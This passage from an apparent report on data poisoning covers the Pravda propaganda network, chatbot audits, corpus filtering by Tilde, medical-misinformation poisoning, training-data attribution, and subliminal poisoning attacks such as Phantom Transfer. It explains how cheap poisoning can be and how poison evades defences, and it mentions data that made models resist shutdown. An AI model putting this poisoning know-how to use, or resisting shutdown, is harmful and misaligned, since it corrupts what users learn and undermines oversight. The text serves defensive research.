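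The sites copy articles without rewording them, so the network is not strictly a paraphrased campaign. Deduplication could remove many of its articles within one language. But a translation shares almost no n-grams with the original, so the versions in different languages are semantic duplicates.

### How much has reached Common Crawl

The network has grown much larger since then. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, has collected 15,046,455 articles published since June 2023 on 88 sites in 47 languages. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports recent output of around 18,000 articles a day, although the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. VIGINUM's higher site count goes back to 2013 and includes some sites that were already offline.

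About 12 million of the articles date from 2025 and 2026, which leaves roughly 3 million for the first year and a half. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, had estimated 3.6 million for 2024 alone by extrapolating from a sample. CheckFirst removed likely duplicates, which may explain part of the difference.

According to CheckFirst, DFRLab found around 40,000 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl. The network's English hub alone had published 2.4 million by October 2026, so Common Crawl held less than 2% of the network's English output. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

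That is still far more than the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor. If FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the counted pages, about 3,500 would reach training. But they cover many different stories, so only a few would relate to any one belief. The count also leaves out the other 46 languages. In the smaller languages, the network could make up a much larger share of the available text, as state media do.

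Some of the network's claims may also reach training data through Wikipedia, which developers commonly include. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Russian and Ukrainian pages accounted for 79% of the links and English ones for 7%. Blocking the network's domains would not remove the Wikipedia pages. However, a model trained on those pages would learn only what the Wikipedia editors wrote, not the text of the linked articles, and many of the links supported biographies or chronologies.

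### What the chatbot audits measured

These counts show exposure, but the public dispute is about what chatbots say. The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

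Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. An answer counted as repeating a claim even if it urged caution. When NewsGuard asked why Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots explained why, although he had not banned it.

The Pravda network may not have been the source of all these errors. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a false claim without linking to the network. Some of those claims may have come from other sources, and some from assumptions in the questions.

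In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Most answers that cited it also warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation.

Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, and three concerned well-known claims that major media had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited the network, and the prompts about obscure stories produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across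 all kinds of prompts.

The pattern of citations is informative, but the two explanations can both be true. If no reliable outlet covers a story, a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day may well fill the gap. The paper acknowledges that a campaign could target such gaps, but calls this unlikely here because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. The evidence is also thin because it comes from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times.

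In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, asking about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about false or contested claims, and Mistral did so in 71%.

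Those percentages include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. The results also varied between runs. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

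*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, is the largest audit. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants to questions that voters might ask about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly state-run media and institutions. The answers were generally factual.

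| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 of the network's false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on obscure and well-known claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited the network |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in three languages | 18,263 | 4.0% to 34.6% cited hostile-state sources |

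Most of the disagreement is about what to ask chatbots and what to count. There is a good chance that a chatbot will repeat an obscure false claim when a user asks about it, but few users do. The slant of a question also matters. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the invasion of Ukraine, and more often when the question favoured Russia. In another study, ISD found that popular models rarely cited the Pravda network.

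Data voids can't explain every citation either. In the Latvian study, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants select sources, because citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. The result was similar for questions about Sweden's 2026 election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources.

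None of the four audits can show what a model learned in training. Three examined chatbots that search the web, and NewsGuard tested some that do and some that don't, without publishing results for each chatbot. In several cases, the dates rule out training as the source of a false claim. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, citing an article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. GDI's question about Volnoye concerned a Russian announcement from July 2026, which Mistral repeated in August.

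To isolate the effect of training data, a researcher would have to turn off web search and ask about claims the network published well before the model's training data ended. Comparing the answers with those of an earlier model, trained before the claims existed, would show whether the newer model had learned the claims or was just agreeing with the question. Even then, the model might have learned them from Russian state media rather than from the network's copies.

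### What TildeOpen removed

The Latvian company Tilde filtered out the Pravda network even though the network's effect is uncertain. Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a filter for Russian propaganda that they believe no developer had used before.

The TildeOpen team began with existing web corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2, and examined the 300 most common domains in each language. They then removed every document, in any language, from domains on public and custom blocklists. The lists covered disinformation sites and outlets under EU sanctions, and the team says the lists included the Pravda network.

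After this step, the Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. The team therefore sorted it into 200 clusters by topic, using a method called Latent Dirichlet Allocation. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

The sum runs over all the topics. Suppose a page is 80% about war and 20% about weather, and the word "front" makes up 1% of the words in the war topic and 0.5% in the weather topic. The expected share of "front" on the page is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.9%. The software finds the topics and mixtures that best fit the actual words. Nobody has to define the topics beforehand, but a person has to decide what each topic is about from its typical words.

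The team deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which held about 5% of the Russian documents. The finished corpus had 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the deleted documents contained about 4 billion tokens if they were of average length.

Bergmanis and colleagues give separate reasons for the two steps. They describe removing sanctioned domains as a legal obligation in the EU, not an editorial choice. For the topics, they cite Russian law. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison, and an expanded ban on "LGBT propaganda" restricts what people can publish about it. Because the law suppresses other views, Russian pages on these subjects tend to express the state's view, and a model trained on them would learn that view as if it were what Russian speakers think.

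The censorship argument is strong for recent pages from inside Russia, but weaker for pages written before these laws, which older crawls contain, and for pages that Russian speakers publish from Latvia, Ukraine or Germany. The team also cites NewsGuard's audit, but the audit did not separate training from retrieval, so it is poor support for filtering a pretraining corpus.

### What removing topics costs

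Latent Dirichlet Allocation ignores word order, as do the averaged word vectors that Kao used on the net neutrality comments, so its topics don't capture who attacked whom. An exiled journalist's report on a missile strike and a state agency's account of it also use many of the same words, so deleting their cluster removes both.

The team concedes that it may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums where people discuss public affairs. It could also have lost dissenting views. The history cluster presumably also contained pages unrelated to the current war.

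Deleting a topic may not make the remaining text more balanced. If the filter removed 95% of the pages on each side of an argument, the ratio between them would stay the same. Some slanted pages would survive because their main topic was something else, such as food prices or football, and there would be less honest reporting in Russian to counter them. TildeOpen could still learn about the war from text in its other 33 languages, but nobody has checked how much of that knowledge carries over when a user asks in Russian.

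Bergmanis and colleagues did not test how the filter affected the model. A direct comparison would have required a second training run, and the first took about 1.5 million GPU hours. They also ran no systematic tests for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

A developer could have afforded a smaller experiment that trained two models as small as those Graf and colleagues used, one with the deleted clusters in its training data and one without. Asking both models the same questions in Russian and Latvian would have shown whether the filter reduced the slant or mainly left the model without the information to answer.

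### What a blocklist misses

Blocklists take little compute and are easy to explain. A single entry can also cover many sites. Blocking the News-Pravda domain, for example, would block its subdomains for dozens of countries and those named after NATO and Trump. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains, and that blocking it doesn't remove the original articles it republishes.

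GDI found a similar limit in a small retrieval test that gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its web searches. The list cut the number of answers that drew on search results including those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. The claims were evidently available elsewhere.

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a much larger test. It collected search results in nine languages for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe. Trained annotators read 2,183 of the pages and found that 388 (18%) supported the narrative, rather than only reporting or debunking it.

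The researchers combined four public lists of propaganda sites and flagged every page from a listed domain. The combined blocklist caught 35% of the supporting pages, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported the narrative, for an F1 of 0.39. It missed 251 supporting pages, 69% of which were on sites run by mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were a "boomerang" for Europe.

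Two of the four lists came from studies published in 2017 and 2019, so a current list would probably do better. But even a blocklist expanded to include every blog, research institute and other minor site where it had missed a supporting page would catch only about 55% of the supporting pages. To catch the rest, a corpus builder would have to block the mainstream sites too, and would lose far more honest text than propaganda.

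These misses matter more to a developer who wants to keep a narrative out of a model than to one who is looking for a coordinated campaign, because the *taz* commentary may be one writer's sincere opinion. For finding campaigns, the main weakness of a blocklist is that somebody has to discover the campaign first. Pravda-fr had been publishing for more than seven months when VIGINUM exposed it. The kettle firm's 80 sites would not be on any list, and with about four pages each they would not be among the 300 most common domains that Tilde examined.

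SWARM also gives a rough idea of how many other pages a filter loses by removing whole topics to exclude propaganda. Of its 248 Russian pages, 36% supported the narrative in question, so deleting all of them would remove almost two other pages for each one that did. The ratio for TildeOpen could be quite different, because search results are not a random sample of a training corpus and the queries covered only some of the subjects that Tilde deleted.

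### Judging each page instead

Tonneau and colleagues also gave models each page with a yes-or-no question, such as whether sanctions primarily harm the EU. GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 0.73 on the original text and 0.71 on English translations. GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, scored 0.70 on the translations. Classifiers that the team trained on its own labels reached only about 0.5, probably because they had few supporting pages to train on.

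The smaller models often treated a page that only discussed a narrative as if it supported it. Human annotators made the same mistake. Their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and a third annotator settled 16% of the cases, usually by deciding that the page did not support the narrative. Annotators disagreed least about concrete claims and most about evaluative ones, such as whether Russia's economy can prosper under sanctions. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be on pages about which reasonable readers disagree.

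On the English translations, GPT-5.4 caught 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support one. Its precision would be much lower in a whole corpus, where such pages are rarer, as with the judge in the Olmo 3 search. If 1% of the pages supported a narrative instead of 18%, only about 11% of the pages it flagged would be true cases at the same error rates.

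It would do better on a collection where propaganda is common, such as the clusters that Tilde deleted. GPT-5.4's F1 on Russian pages was 0.82, its best result in any language. A developer could use topics only to choose which pages a model should read, then delete the ones it judged to support a narrative. That would keep much of the reporting and dissent that TildeOpen lost, but the model would have to read about 4 billion tokens. The developer would also still need a list of narratives to ask about, and a page that supports one of them may have no connection to any campaign.

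## Medical misinformation in The Pile: checking claims and tracing them back

A model can judge whether a page supports a narrative only if someone has already written the narrative down. In medicine, a defender can start from a catalogue of established facts and treat any claim outside it as suspect. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of check in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using models they had poisoned. They applied it to the models' answers, so a defender would still have to find the training documents behind a flagged answer.

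### The poisoned models

The Pile is a public training corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and other collections. TechSpot reports that the team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million references to them in The Pile. Most were in papers and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, but a significant share came from Common Crawl, where nobody reviews the content.

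GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote false articles about ten topics in each field, such as articles that played down the risks of an operation. The 50,000 articles for one field averaged 600 tokens each and cost less than $100 in total. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that the team generated all 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

The researchers trained six poisoned models of 1.3 billion parameters and a clean one for comparison. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the 31.4 billion training tokens. The 1% dose is 314 million tokens, but the set of articles contains only about 30 million, so each article appeared roughly ten times.

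They then tried smaller doses of false claims about vaccines. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of about 100 billion tokens. That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. This presumably means percentage points, since the team reviewed only hundreds of passages by hand, probably too few to detect a relative change that small. The prompts the models had to complete included "side effects of" and "dangers", so ordinary questions might draw fewer harmful answers.

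TechSpot reports that the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the articles had not targeted, so a bad answer about one drug could come from pages about another.

The team estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the poison must make up the same share of a corpus whatever its size. If a fixed number of documents is enough, as it was for the 250-document backdoor, the attack would cost even less.

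Poisoned documents don't have to look like research articles. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used false claims collected from Facebook, and these affected answers across the whole topic without any trigger.

### Why medical exams missed the poison

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including questions from US and Indian medical exams. One benchmark covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, while the articles for each field covered ten, so few questions would involve the false claims. Models this small probably also do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

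Alber and colleagues also tried three ways to repair poisoned models. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful answers. But the team acknowledges that the models had not learned to follow instructions. The first two attempts are therefore weak evidence about finished chatbots.

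### Looking up each claim

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, each made up of two things and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The team's check has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the medical statements in an answer as triplets.
2. An embedding model trained on PubMed searches matches each part of a triplet to the closest entry in a graph called BIOS, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores looser ones.
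3. The program looks for the matched triplet among the 416,302 in the graph. It treats the statement as true if the triplet is there and as false if it isn't.
4. If the original statement contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict.

Suppose an answer says that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, which is bleeding in the brain. The closest match is the triplet "aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke", which is not in the graph, so the third step gives "false" and the fourth correctly changes it to "true".

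The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply the following results for every 1,000 passages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 715 harmful passages | 657 | 58 |
| 285 harmless passages | 161 | 124 |

The false-alarm rate was therefore about 56% (161 of 285). If only 1 in 100 answers were harmful, rather than most of them as in this test, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be harmful. For a test in which people did the extraction instead of GPT-4, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%, which suggests that many of the errors come from the extraction step.

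At either rate, a corpus builder could not delete every page that fails the check. Triplets might be more useful for grouping pages. The two differently worded sentences about limescale and the Brenlow could both become "Brenlow / does not need / descaling", and a defender could then count how many sites make the same unsupported claim. Alber and colleagues did not test this, and it would require running a language model on every page.

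### Subjects without an agreed set of facts

The check can recognise a true statement only if the graph contains it. The team also tried UMLS, a US government collection of medical vocabularies, which contained only about 11% of the true relationships in their test. For example, UMLS has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS as the graph, the check caught slightly more harmful passages (94.5%), but its precision fell to 72.1% because it flagged more true statements.

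Medicine suits the method because researchers agree on many relations and publish them, so software could compile the BIOS graph from PubMed papers and abstracts. No comparable record exists for new kettles, so the check would flag honest claims about a real kettle as well as the praise for the Brenlow. Whether a Citroen is better than a Renault is partly a matter of taste. In a political dispute, whoever compiled the graph would be deciding who is right. The graph would also always lag behind new events. On the day Russia announced the capture of Volnoye, the check would have flagged the claim whether or not it was true.

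Even graphs built from the medical literature can be wrong, since PubMed contains outdated treatments. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt these graphs.

### Tracing shared wording

If a tester gets a suspicious answer, the developer can look for its source in the training data. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages that a model's answer shares word for word with its training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest OLMo 2 model, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

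Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works. Software first sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, much like the entries in a dictionary. A search can then halve the list at each step, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. For each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs that are least likely by this measure:

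P(run) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the i-th token's share of the corpus. Long runs and runs with rare words have the lowest values. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining run and ranks them by relevance. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on one machine without graphics cards, with the index on 40 TB of disks.

If a chatbot recommended "the Brenlow kettle", this tool would probably find some of the planted pages, because almost no other page contains that phrase. It would be much harder to trace a false claim about a vaccine if the chatbot stated it in words that don't appear in the planted pages.

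*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* found a similar weakness in computer code.

 

The 2026 study replaced names in the code, and each new name broke up a run of matching text. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token excerpts. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks.

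Liu and colleagues point out that an exact match also doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The phrase may appear in many documents, and the model may have learned the claim from the others.

### Estimating each document's influence

Influence estimates address the question of cause. They predict how an answer would change if the model had trained without a particular document. Retraining a model for every document would be impossibly expensive, so the estimates use gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction of that text. The standard formula is

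influence(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(q) is the gradient for the answer, g(d) is the gradient for the document, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Dropping H and scaling both gradients to length 1 gives their cosine similarity. A document then scores high if training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on the answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a refined version called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took 87 TB. At that rate, an index of OLMo 2's 3.1 billion pretraining documents would take about 730 TB. Computing the gradients would also require roughly as much compute as training on the corpus once,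 and every new model would need its own index.

The team traced 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. TrackStar's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 51.5% of them, compared with 84.5% for BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, and 82.6% for an embedding search. But the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. One further training step on a passage found by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for one found by the keyword search.

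The two results are compatible because a passage can influence the model's answer without stating the fact. It may mention only one of the names, or make a common answer more likely in general. A defender who wants to find pages that repeat a claim should therefore start with a text search.

Retraining gives a stricter test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained new models without sentences that linked pairs of names, such as Paris and France. They traced only the facts that a model had learned with those sentences but not without them. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences linked the two names. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of one method's top sentences mentioned only one of the names. The project took 1,730 GPU-hours, even though the models were small, with at most 5.6 billion training tokens, and the search covered a sample of about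 five million sentences.

Removing the sentences also had little effect overall. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts its corpus supported fell only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. Deleting every page that states a claim may therefore not stop a new model from making it, although a claim about an invented kettle would have less indirect support than a fact about France.

### Tracing reworded and poisoned data

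Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a paraphrased campaign in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. In one task, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. Keyword search still worked well because the facts contained distinctive names or words, as the kettle pages do.

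Part of the problem may be that influence estimates measure the effect of removing a single document. If 50 pages make the same claim, removing one changes little. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such estimates can miss the effect of a group of documents.

Yu and colleagues found another cause. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The standard measure of prediction error also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently:

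standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99, the standard gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient. So with the standard gradient, the better a model has learned a false claim, the less the key words in the planted pages add to those pages' scores. Using log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The main comparison took about 2,400 GPU-hours, even though the datasets were tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

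In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) gave nine models extra pretraining on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewordings of them. They then asked the models about the articles and tried to trace the answers back to the articles. The table shows how often the top ten results included the right article or a valid rewording. The first column of results uses the best of eleven text searches for each model and type of question. The second uses a ranking model trained on answers with known sources.

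| Type of question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

MinHash found the source at most 0.1% of the time for two of the larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rewording is one reason, but a short answer also shares few n-grams with a whole article even without rewording. The ranker did better, but a defender would need examples with known sources to train it and would have to search billions of documents in a real corpus.

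Tests on deliberately poisoned data have used fine-tuning sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a search for backdoored examples that made up 5% of a set of 5,000. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar, but a method that also used the model's internal representations found nearly all the poisoned ones. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for summarisation models. It assumes poisoned examples affect the model unusually strongly, so it shortlists the examples with the highest influence scores, and a second filter then checks their meaning. That assumption may fail for a paraphrased campaign, because each page could have little influence by itself.

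### From one answer to a group of pages

To investigate one suspicious answer, a developer can write down its claim and search the corpus for it by keyword and by meaning, as in the search of Olmo 3's data. It would then be feasible to compute influence scores for the few hundred closest pages instead of the whole corpus, and these scores could help show which of those pages affected the model.

A defender looking for an unknown campaign doesn't know which claim to search for, and the answer provides it. But a tester has to ask about kettles to get that answer, and can only do so after the model has trained on the pages. Training a small trial model on the same corpus could give an earlier warning, though probably a weaker one, since small doses shifted the smallest models least in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

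## Winter Soldier and Phantom Transfer: poison with no shared message to find

Searching a corpus by meaning can find a campaign only if its pages have much the same message, and some poison has no shared message. Researchers have trained models to give responses that no training document contained, and have made models express fondness for a politician by training them on answers that never mentioned him.

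### Secrets that are not in the text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to help a dataset's owner find out whether someone trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten more, and publishes neither. Software then writes passages that push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would, and the owner scatters these passages through the dataset.

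The team trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which about 0.003% were poison. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the response were among its 20 most likely predictions. For five-token responses, the smallest model had 20% of the tokens in its top 20, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so the chance that a clean model would get all five is

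(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

The models had clearly learned something about the secret. But ranking a token in the top 20 is a much weaker result than writing it, and the secret was a string of random tokens rather than a belief.

Further training on a billion tokens of clean text did not change the scores. The team did not test chat training. As with the 250-document backdoor, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the corpus. With about 150,000 poisoned tokens, a 360-million-parameter model scored 25% on a corpus of 5 billion tokens and 20% on one of 20 billion, though the effect in this test was weak from the start.

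The poisoned passages are gibberish. Part of the published sample reads "dubbed evolvedeastern entranceHop Lawrence titledHop Walter". Pieces of the secret response, "PA fulfil evolvedHop Walter", appear throughout the sample, although the whole response never does. Bouaziz and colleagues write that the poison has no n-gram in common with the secret, but that is not true of this sample. A search for rare strings that recur across documents might therefore link the passages, even though they have no meaning to compare.

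Simple filters would probably catch these passages too. A public quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them as low quality. The team also expects a perplexity filter to work, but the average perplexity it reports, 8.6, would be normal for ordinary prose, and it gives no figure for clean text. Deduplication would also help, because the passages repeat. According to the paper's main text, each secret had 64 passages of 256 tokens, about 16,000 tokens in all, so a dose of 150,000 tokens repeats each passage about nine times.

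### Preferences carried by the wording

Fluent text can also carry a trait that nobody can detect by reading the text. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on that text picks up the trait.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins and had it reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of these rewordings. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's rewordings. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been chance.

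The teacher then reworded insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. The researchers used a second model to check the rewordings and found that fewer than 0.5% had softened the insult. A search by meaning would group these sentences as criticism of dolphins, so a defender who read them would expect the opposite of what the student learned. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers with Llama-3.1-8B.

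### Phantom Transfer and its eleven defences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted admiration for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. A teacher model with that attitude gave short answers to general questions, and the team removed every answer that a keyword list or a language model connected with the admired subject. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, a teacher that admired Catholicism gave the capital of Spain as "Madrid".

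This attack targets fine-tuning, and in the main tests all the training examples came from the biased teacher. But in most of the pretraining experiments described earlier, poison made up 0.1% of the data or less.

The team asked the trained models roughly 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…". Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers almost never named the planted subject. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named it after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3 with different defences.

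| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, compared with clean answers | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model told about the attack and its target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Four methods based on embeddings | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
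| Another model rewords every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The team counts eleven defences, including random removal and less informed versions of the word-frequency and language-model filters. No version of either filter flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers, and they flagged clean answers about as often. The classifier stopped the attack only for Stalin, even though it was trained on poisoned examples for all four subjects, which a real defender would not have.

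Rewording cut the rate by more than half for three of the four subjects in the table, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. It had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, which named Reagan 60% of the time, down from 80%.

The test was unusually hard for the embedding methods. They look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and here there was no clean majority. Semantic deduplication would probably fail even on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, because an answer about Madrid is closest in embedding space to other answers about Madrid, whoever wrote them.

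Questioning the finished models worked better. When the team asked models with a planted preference for Reagan about their favourite things, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge found much less in models that had learned to favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

### Harmless facts and ordinary-looking data

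Training on facts that are harmless individually can give a model a persona. Draganov and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on facts about Hitler made a model take on his persona. In another of these experiments, 208 outdated names of American birds made GPT-4.1 answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Mixing 90 poisoned examples with 3,000 ordinary ones was enough to produce a persona that appeared only with a trigger. A similarity search might group the bird names, but the group would look like a list of birds. The Hitler facts were easier to catch. A language model told what to look for removed all of them, as did a filter that compared word frequencies with those in clean data.

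Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such data. They produced 6,575 fine-tuning sets of about 150 examples each, which induced behaviours such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. With one exception, fewer than 0.5% of the examples in one set had a near-duplicate, in wording or meaning, in another set made by the same method to induce the same behaviour. A defender who had one set therefore could not use it to find another.

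Reading the data helped a little. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers correctly named a behaviour that the set induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets happened to induce. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same set again.

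### When clean data strengthens poison

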